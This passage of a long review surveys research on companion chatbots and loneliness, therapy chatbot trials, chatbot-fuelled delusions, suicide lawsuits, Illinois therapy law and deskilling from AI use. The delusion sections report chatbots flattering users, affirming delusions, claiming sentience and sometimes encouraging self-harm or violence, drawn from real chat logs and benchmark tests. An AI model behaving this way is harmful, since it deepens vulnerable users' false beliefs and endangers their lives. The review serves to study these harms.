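Folk and Dunn surveyed people four times, four months apart, so they could check repeatedly whether changes in loneliness followed changes in chatbot use, or the reverse. They also asked about break-ups, house moves and other events that might cause both. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use later felt more isolated. But the researchers measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, low connection predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use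 did not predict lower connection. They describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. Only 979 participants completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

Zhang and colleagues lost even more participants. About 63% did not return, mostly because they had left the website the researchers recruited them from. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively, so they did not represent the original group. The researchers adjusted the results using each person's estimated chance of returning, but this can only account for the reasons for leaving that they measured.

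The study found no direct link between how much people used Character.AI at the start and their well-being a year later. It did find an indirect link, in that heavier users tended to remain heavier users, and people who were using it heavily at the second survey had lower well-being. This indirect link is tiny. Someone one standard deviation above average in early use would end up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being.

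Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the association between later use and well-being. This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey. The results could look the same if users lost touch with friends during the year and then talked more to a chatbot.

Both studies that tested whether unhappy people turn to AI found that they do. The long studies of whether AI then makes them unhappier are weak and partly disagree. The best evidence on this question is the French trial, which lasted only four weeks.

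### The case that companions help some people

Some experiments also support the case for companion chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a useless chatbot had no effect, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced loneliness a little, and a friendly and empathetic one reduced it most, after a single 15-minute conversation. In another experiment, participants talked to the chatbot every day for a week, with similar results. A summary by the business school Sasin, also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, says that the chatbot worked better for lonelier people but that the relief was temporary.

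These results are compatible with the longer trials, because a conversation can bring temporary relief without reducing loneliness over time. UBC's students also felt better after talking to Sam, but were just as lonely two weeks later. Temporary relief still has value, especially for someone who has no better option. The students had thousands of potential friends on campus, whereas an 85-year-old who cannot leave her flat may have nobody to text. Dunn has suggested that companions could be valuable for isolated people such as older adults.

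There is some weak evidence for this. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but describes no comparison group. People who join a programme when they are at their loneliest often improve anyway. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future centre (2026), 59% of people who used AI as a companion agreed that it gave them the support they needed. The French participants also liked their conversations, but still became lonelier. Sahandi and Banks found that users with closer bonds to an AI felt much more cared for, but that the closeness of the bond had little to do with how lonely they were.

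Isolated people may also be most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Those users may have been worse off to begin with, but if they were not, companions would be harming the people companies most want to help.

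### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would recruit lonely adults who do not yet use a companion chatbot and follow them for a year, because four weeks is too short to tell whether the effects build up or fade as the novelty wears off. The researchers would randomly assign people to talk to a companion chatbot every day, write a private journal on the same topics for the same length of time, or carry on as usual. Some people in the last two groups would probably start using chatbots during the year. The researchers would record this but still compare the groups as originally assigned, which might make any effect look smaller than it is.

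Loneliness would be the main outcome, measured every few months and again some time after the daily task ended. The French researchers' other outcomes are worth copying, particularly meals eaten alone and meetings with friends, because these are more concrete than feelings. The French plan also included a question about how much money people would want for giving up AI for a week. Researchers could ask this about companion chatbots only, to measure attachment without borrowing from phone addiction scales. They could also ask everyone to stop using the chatbots for a week and see who managed it.

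Such a trial would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 1,600 people in each at the end. In Folk and Dunn's study, only 46% of participants completed every survey. If the same share stayed to the end of the new trial, researchers would have to start with about 3,400 people in each group, or a little over 10,000 across all three, which is fewer than the French trial had.

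If the chatbot users ended the year lonelier than both other groups, the chatbot would be the likely cause. If the journal writers became just as lonely as the chatbot users, the more likely cause would be that both groups focused on their own troubles every day.

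## Chatbots in mental distress: treatment, delusions and suicide

Chatbot conversations may help or harm people with depression, anxiety or psychosis more than the volunteers in most loneliness trials. A few use a chatbot that researchers designed as a treatment and tested on patients, such as Therabot, from Dartmouth College in the United States. Far more use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not build for therapy. Either kind could make a crisis worse, for example by agreeing with a delusion or responding badly to someone who is suicidal.

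Evidence about one of these situations rarely applies to another. For example, we cannot judge whether ChatGPT is safe in a crisis from a successful trial of Therabot, or whether Therabot is useful from a death that followed months of conversation with ChatGPT.

### Trials of chatbots built as treatment

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot that composes its replies instead of picking them from a script. The researchers recruited 210 adults who had clinically significant depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

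Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in symptoms of anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures compare users of the chatbot, Therabot, with how they were before the trial, but people on the waiting list improved too. On the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27, the Therabot group's average fell by 7.93 points over eight weeks and the waiting-list group's by 4.22. The waiting-list group therefore improved more than half as much without Therabot, and the best estimate of what the chatbot added is about 3.7 points.

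At eight weeks, the groups differed by 0.79 standard deviations in anxiety and 0.63 in weight concerns. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The estimates are imprecise, however. For weight concerns, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07, almost no effect, to 1.18.

Many people recover without treatment, and comparison with a waiting list accounts for this, but not for the attention and hope that come with almost any treatment. Participants in the Therabot trial knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Someone given a new app may look for signs of progress, while someone told to wait may feel let down or delay seeking other help. Both reactions would make the chatbot seem more effective than it is.

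Therabot's senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but no one in the trial was assigned to a therapist. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from C4TBH, the Dartmouth centre where Jacobson works, calls for a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length.

The other prominent trial tested prevention. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either a waiting list or Flourish, an app with a chatbot called Sunnie. Sunnie holds short conversations and suggests activities, many involving other people, such as complimenting someone. After six weeks, students with the app reported more pleasant feelings than those without it, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups, but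 slightly faster in the app group.

Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly, perhaps because most of the students were not ill and used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week. The benefits are uncertain because the researchers tested many outcomes and most of the positive results were only just statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third holds shares in it, although researchers without such ties recruited the students and collected the data.

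### What changes with a different control group

Trials are a harder test of therapy chatbots when the control group is also given something to do. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no intervention in 147 people who were not in psychiatric treatment. After three weeks, the two chatbot groups had improved by almost the same amount on the PHQ-9 depression scale, and both had improved more than the group with no intervention. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale.

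*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials with university students and analyses the two kinds of control group separately. Two of the trials compared a problem-solving chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns what people type into questions. Two other reviews, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (November 2026), cover chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits.

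The table gives effects in standard deviations at the end of treatment. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms in the group with the therapy chatbot.

| Source | Comparison | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Chatbot against waiting list or minimal help | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| Shao and colleagues | MYLO against ELIZA | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Kuta and colleagues | Therapy chatbot against no intervention | −0.47 on the PHQ-9 | −0.37 (not significant) |
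| Kuta and colleagues | Therapy chatbot against ChatGPT | 0.03 on the PHQ-9 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Gong and colleagues | CBT chatbot against any control, 29 trials | −0.55 | −0.26 |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | CBT chatbot against control, up to 10 trials | −0.40 | −0.03 (not significant) |

Therapy chatbots usually beat doing nothing, at least for depression, but no trial in the table shows that they beat another chatbot. Most of the benefit may come from putting a problem into words, or from expecting to feel better. But the comparisons between chatbots are too small to rule out a real advantage. For depression, the MYLO trials are compatible with MYLO having anything from a medium advantage to a large disadvantage compared with ELIZA. The trial by Kuta and colleagues had 44 people in the therapy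 group, and 39% of them completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

The benefits also seem to fade. In Gong and colleagues' review, the effect on depression had shrunk to 0.32 standard deviations at follow-up, and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

Many of the trials tested older chatbots that follow scripts or choose from prepared replies. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of studies of adolescents and young adults, found the most reliable effect on depression among chatbots that choose from prepared replies. Its estimate for generative chatbots was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Developers of generative counselling chatbots have mostly measured the quality of the text. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental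 Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of these systems and found no registered randomised trial. Eighteen of the studies used automatic language scores, such as how closely a reply's wording matches a reference answer.

### The staff behind Therabot

The Therabot trial tested a chatbot supervised by trained staff, who checked its replies after it sent them and contacted participants when something went wrong. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

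About 95% of the group used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If the chatbot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. Removing the staff might therefore hardly change the average depression score. But one uncorrected reply could matter a great deal to the person who received it, and a trial of about 100 users is too small to show how often such replies would cause harm.

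Staff reviewed Therabot's replies only after participants had received them, so a human did not make the final decision. If a clinician had to approve every message, Therabot could no longer answer immediately in the middle of the night, when its use tended to rise. Reviewing replies afterwards kept them fast but meant that a few bad ones would reach participants.

The trial's first author, the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeated the researchers' warning that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis if clinicians don't oversee them.

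### General-purpose chatbots in mental health care

Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models, published up to March 2026. They excluded models that developers had specially trained for therapy, such as Therabot. Only seven of the studies collected new data as people used a model. The others relied on invented cases or existing records.

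The review includes a meta-analysis of diagnosis and screening, but not of treatment. It combines the results of eight studies to estimate how well three OpenAI models detected depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or suicide risk. GPT-4 detected the problem in 83% of the people who had it and correctly cleared 77% of those who did not.

In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed, a model with those rates would find 83 of them and miss 17. It would also wrongly flag 207 of the other 900, so most of the people it flagged would not be depressed. A doctor could use such a model to decide which patients to question further, but should not diagnose anyone based on its output alone. These rates also may not hold elsewhere. Leung and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 might detect anywhere from 2% to 100% of cases in a new setting. They concluded that the evidence does not support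 routine unsupervised use of general-purpose models, particularly for diagnosis, crisis response or therapy.

### How many people use chatbots for support

Two surveys published in November 2026 found very different levels of chatbot use for mental health support among young people. In one, 34% of 1,500 American adults aged 18 to 24 had ever used a chatbot for this purpose. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on the other survey. University of Oxford researchers analysed answers from 24,132 pupils in England and found that 662 (2.7%) had used a general-purpose chatbot for such support in the past year.

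Both figures could be right. "Ever" covers a longer period than "in the past year", and the Americans were adults, while the pupils were mostly aged 11 to 18. The English survey also ran from February to May 2025, so its results were well over a year old when they came out. Wording may matter too, because the English survey listed chatbots among other sources of mental health support, from websites to clinics. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to stop worrying about an exam might not think of that as mental health support, but might answer yes to a question about advice on stress.

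Neither figure should be taken to represent young people in general. The English schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool and joined through local contacts. Nearly 8,000 pupils stopped before they reached the questions on support. Dolan cites a review of surveys in which between 3% and 70% of AI users turned to AI for emotional support, a range that is wide largely because the surveys defined such support differently.

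Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed 812 new patients at a German psychotherapy clinic and found that 245 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot in one, and about two thirds of those found it unhelpful. The same patients generally rated their chatbots positively overall, perhaps because a chatbot may explain panic attacks well but help little during one. People whom a chatbot helped through a crisis may have been less likely to come to the clinic, in which case the survey would understate how much chatbots help in crises.

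### How a chatbot might strengthen a delusion

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. People whose delusions journalists report as "AI psychosis" have not always been diagnosed with psychosis. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026). Nobody knows the total number of cases.

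Suppose an engineer notices a pattern in prime numbers and asks a chatbot whether the pattern could be used to break the codes that protect banks. He doubts it. A sycophantic chatbot calls the idea remarkable and offers reasons why it might work. He becomes a little more confident and writes with more conviction, and the chatbot matches his tone. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány and colleagues, 2025) compares this loop to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

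This can happen even if the engineer is not gullible. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who weighs evidence perfectly, and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still lead that user into a false belief, even if it stated only true facts, by leaving out the facts on the other side. For example, suppose the engineer starts with a 1% belief in his theory and hears ten facts, each twice as likely to turn up if the theory is true as if it is false. If he wrongly assumes that the chatbot chose them impartially, he will correctly calculate that his theory is about 91% likely. This kind of model shows that sycophancy can be enough to cause a delusion, but not how often this happens to real users, who may also ask a colleague or lose interest.

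A long conversation could make the problem worse, because the chatbot bases each reply on the earlier messages. After 300 messages about the engineer's breakthrough, the most natural reply is another one about it. The chatbot's memory could then carry the theory into new conversations, so closing the chat would no longer give him a fresh start. Some users carry context over by hand. One man in a study of chat logs saved a description of his chatbot's personality and pasted it into new conversations to bring "her" back.

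Isolation removes the people who might disagree. If the engineer stops seeing friends because they seem dull or sceptical, the chatbot becomes his main source of opinion on his theory. He may also stay up late, since the chatbot is always available. Losing sleep can trigger mania in people prone to it and impair anyone's judgement. It can also be an early symptom of mania, in which case the long nights with the chatbot would be a result of the illness. Chat logs show when a person was typing but not why they were awake, so they can't be used to tell whether the lost sleep was a cause of the mania or a symptom of it.

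### What the chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers listed 28 things a message might contain, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model label every message. They checked a sample of 560 labels themselves, and the model matched their majority judgment in 78% of cases.

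More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and about 21% implied that the chatbot was conscious or had feelings. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they otherwise did. This does not prove that romance kept people talking, because people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely both to express love and to continue the conversation.

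The researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and chatbots discouraged violence in about 17% of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% in one passage and a third in others. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

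These findings describe conversations that had already gone badly. The researchers had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so they could not tell whether sycophancy was more common in harmful conversations than in ordinary ones. They also had no diagnoses or medical records, and a sample of volunteers cannot show how common such cases are. The logs do show that chatbots sometimes encouraged dangerous ideas in real conversations with vulnerable people.

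*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta and colleagues, 2026) also studied the logs of 19 users, to see who was influencing whom. It measured separately how each side's earlier messages affected its own later messages and how they affected the other side's. Users and chatbots both contributed to the delusions, but the strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones, and it lasted a long time. This fits the idea that a long conversation locks a chatbot into a theme. However, a delusion that deepened for some other reason, such as an untreated illness, could produce a similar pattern.

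### What benchmark tests add

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models would do better in some of these conversations. It used 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 users' conversations. A different model replied to each user message, and another model scored the reply for 16 behaviours. The table shows two groups of these behaviours, one that includes endorsing delusions and claiming to be sentient, and another that includes expressing love or a special bond.

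| Model | Delusional behaviours | Relationship behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies, mostly by GPT-4o | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, but newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviours only 32.3% of the time. More reasoning time made little difference. One model's reasoning ruled out claiming sentience as a scientific fact, but allowed the model to describe itself as "alive" within the story.

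Longer conversations made some behaviours worse. When the researchers added another 350 messages before an excerpt, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is the most direct evidence of the effect of conversation length, because the researchers changed the length while keeping the user's latest message the same.

GPT-4o's lower score on the second test has at least two possible explanations. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the original replies were especially bad, so new replies would probably look better by chance. The replay also left out the memory and hidden instructions that users' chatbots may have had. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that the test may underestimate the problem in real use. The test also cannot show how a user would have responded to a better reply, such as whether the engineer would have dropped his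 theory or switched to a different chatbot.

Other tests use invented conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) took models through 12-step scenarios based on published reports and found that all of them tended to perpetuate delusions. The scenarios are easy to repeat with each new model, but they cover only the kinds of delusion already reported. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tests conversations in which the delusions escalate and the AI becomes part of them. It cites evidence that first episodes of psychosis are unusually common among these cases. If that is right, asking users about past diagnoses would miss many of the people at risk.

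### The lawsuits over suicides

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots drew her son into an intense attachment. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November 2025 two legal campaign groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI. According to Moore and colleagues, these include allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide.

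In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would improve the way ChatGPT responds to distress. In a court filing that November, it denied responsibility for Raine's death, attributing the harm to misuse of ChatGPT and saying that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Setzer's mother had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

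In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 American states and territories wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies.

A trial could establish facts that researchers rarely see, since lawyers can obtain full conversation records and question both the family and the company's engineers. But the court would decide whether OpenAI is liable for one person's death, which doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT prevents more suicides than it causes. OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning among its users doesn't answer that question either.

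### Laws that reserve therapy for licensed professionals

In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, one of the first laws to require human decisions in therapy. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI to help keep records and do administrative work such as scheduling. If they use it to record or transcribe a session, they need the client's written consent. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. An AI system may draft a treatment plan, but the act leaves the final decision to a therapist, who must review and approve the plan before using it.

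The act does not cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to provide therapy therefore seems to remain legal, even if a user in Chicago tells it about her depression every night. Nevada also passed a law in 2025 that bars companies from presenting AI as a provider of mental health care. Utah took a lighter approach, requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

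The main objection to the Illinois act is that it reduces access to help. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment. For people who cannot get a therapist, the alternative to a therapy chatbot may be no treatment, and chatbots usually do better than no treatment in trials.

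Supporters of the act can reply that few products on sale have passed such a trial, and that staff checked Therabot's replies. The English survey offers some evidence for each side. Among the pupils who used chatbots for support, 92% had also received help elsewhere, which suggests that most would still have some help if chatbots disappeared, but 63% still wanted more support than they had.

The act may also push people towards less suitable tools. A service that worked like Therabot, with staff reviewing replies after they were sent, would probably be illegal in Illinois because the chatbot talks to the patient. Patients could still use ChatGPT, with no clinician reading the conversation. Lawmakers could avoid this by licensing individual therapy chatbots that had done well in a trial and had staff ready to step in. Patients would get immediate replies, but no one would approve each message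 before it was sent.

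## Loss of skill from relying on AI

Deskilling is the loss of a skill from letting a machine do the work. Illinois requires a therapist to approve any treatment plan drafted by AI, but this protects patients only if the therapist can tell a good plan from a bad one. A therapist who has not written a plan for five years may have become worse at judging them.

In experiments, people who have just relied on a chatbot tend to do worse when they can no longer use it. It is much less certain that experienced professionals lose their skills permanently. The result of the best-known study of doctors has several other possible explanations, and a later trial found no lasting loss.

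### What the calculator shows

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had, as when a bookkeeper can no longer multiply large numbers on paper. Her apprentice, who has always used a calculator, never had the skill. Doctors increasingly call this "never-skilling", according to Adam Rodman, a Boston physician, in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025). It is harder to detect than deskilling because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

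Neither has to be a problem. If the calculator is reliable and always available, the bookkeeper can spend her time on better questions, such as why a client's expenses have doubled. But she still needs to notice mistakes. If she means to multiply 48 by 21 but types 210 instead of 21, the calculator shows 10,080. She can catch the error by estimating 50 times 20, which is 1,000. Estimating is much easier than long multiplication, so she can give up most of the skill and still check the result.

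Many AI tools can't be checked so easily. To know whether an AI system has missed a growth in a patient's bowel, a doctor has to search for growths herself, which takes the same skill she has handed over. Handing a task to a tool is sensible when the tool rarely fails, or when people can spot its failures without the skill it replaced.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

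*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, they used the system only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on days without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

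Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). After they had started, they found them in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI prompts become less motivated and less focused without them.

Because this comparison is between two periods, the random choice of AI days doesn't help, and anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers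 adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Busier doctors may also have searched more quickly, but the researchers had no data on search times.

Chance could also explain the fall. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period will often have a more typical one in the next, and the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 percentage points. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

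In the second period, doctors using AI also found adenomas in fewer colonoscopies (25.3%) than they had before AI was introduced. If the system worked as well as in earlier randomised trials and the patients were similar, the rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had lost skill from using it. But a change in the patients would explain the low rates both with and without AI. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI could have distinguished these explanations.

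### Replies and a Norwegian trial

In one of several letters the journal published about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the doctors' skills changed but call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilot. Doctors who no longer have to watch every frame might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or on judging which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. The Polish data show no obvious gain to offset the loss, since the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. In their reply to the letters, three of the study's researchers described it as a way to generate hypotheses rather than reach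 definitive conclusions.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

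| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, suggest that deskilling may be temporary. A doctor may search less carefully without the prompts when they will be back the next day, then recover once they are permanently removed.

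The Norwegian trial also compared time periods and had no control group. Its less experienced doctors had roughly 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results do not rule out a lasting fall of about five points. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about extra practice in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unassisted detection. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal".

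Even fewer studies have looked at other medical skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, cites only the Polish study as direct evidence of loss of skill, and concludes that the size and duration of any effect are still unknown.

### Working with a chatbot and then without it

Researchers can test students and office workers more easily than doctors, because they can assign people to use a chatbot and then take it away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57%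 of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

This difference is probably overstated. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with a chatbot could pass that test without understanding fractions. They therefore excluded 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with the chatbot. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an ability test that everyone took beforehand. The difference shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

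Fifteen minutes of using a chatbot can't make someone forget the fractions they learned at school. The people working alone had practised on the earlier problems, while those with the chatbot may have missed that practice or lost the will to try. Nobody earned more for correct answers, so giving up didn't reduce their pay. The experiments are good evidence that using a chatbot can reduce practice and effort, but they can't show what happens after years of use.

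Missing practice can also make it harder to learn something new. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted engineers averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check an AI system's work.

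The same article describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software, but not AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to what deskilling usually means, though losing the software may not have mattered much if it was reliable.

### Brain recordings and critical thinking

In a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. A third wrote with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine and a third with no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain areas is linked, and were worst at quoting from their own essays. Eighteen participants returned for a final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without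 it. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the effects had not fully disappeared, and called their accumulation "cognitive debt".

In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They note that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining clearly how they allowed for false positives, and contradicted themselves about which group quoted better in the final session. The main measure counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a low count does not necessarily mean weak brain activity. Even a real difference might only mean that people paid less attention to an easier task. The search engine group also quoted as well as the group without tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegating more work creates more debt.

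Findings on critical thinking also conflict. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a self-reflection tool for AI users, cites Gerlich's study of 666 people, in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. This may be because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more. In the second fraction experiment, the harm depended on how people used the chatbot. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems, but those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone.

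People chose whether to ask for hints, so those who did may have been more motivated. But Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. These results fit the view that AI weakens thinking mainly when it does the thinking for people, and a survey of how often people use AI can't detect this.

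### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

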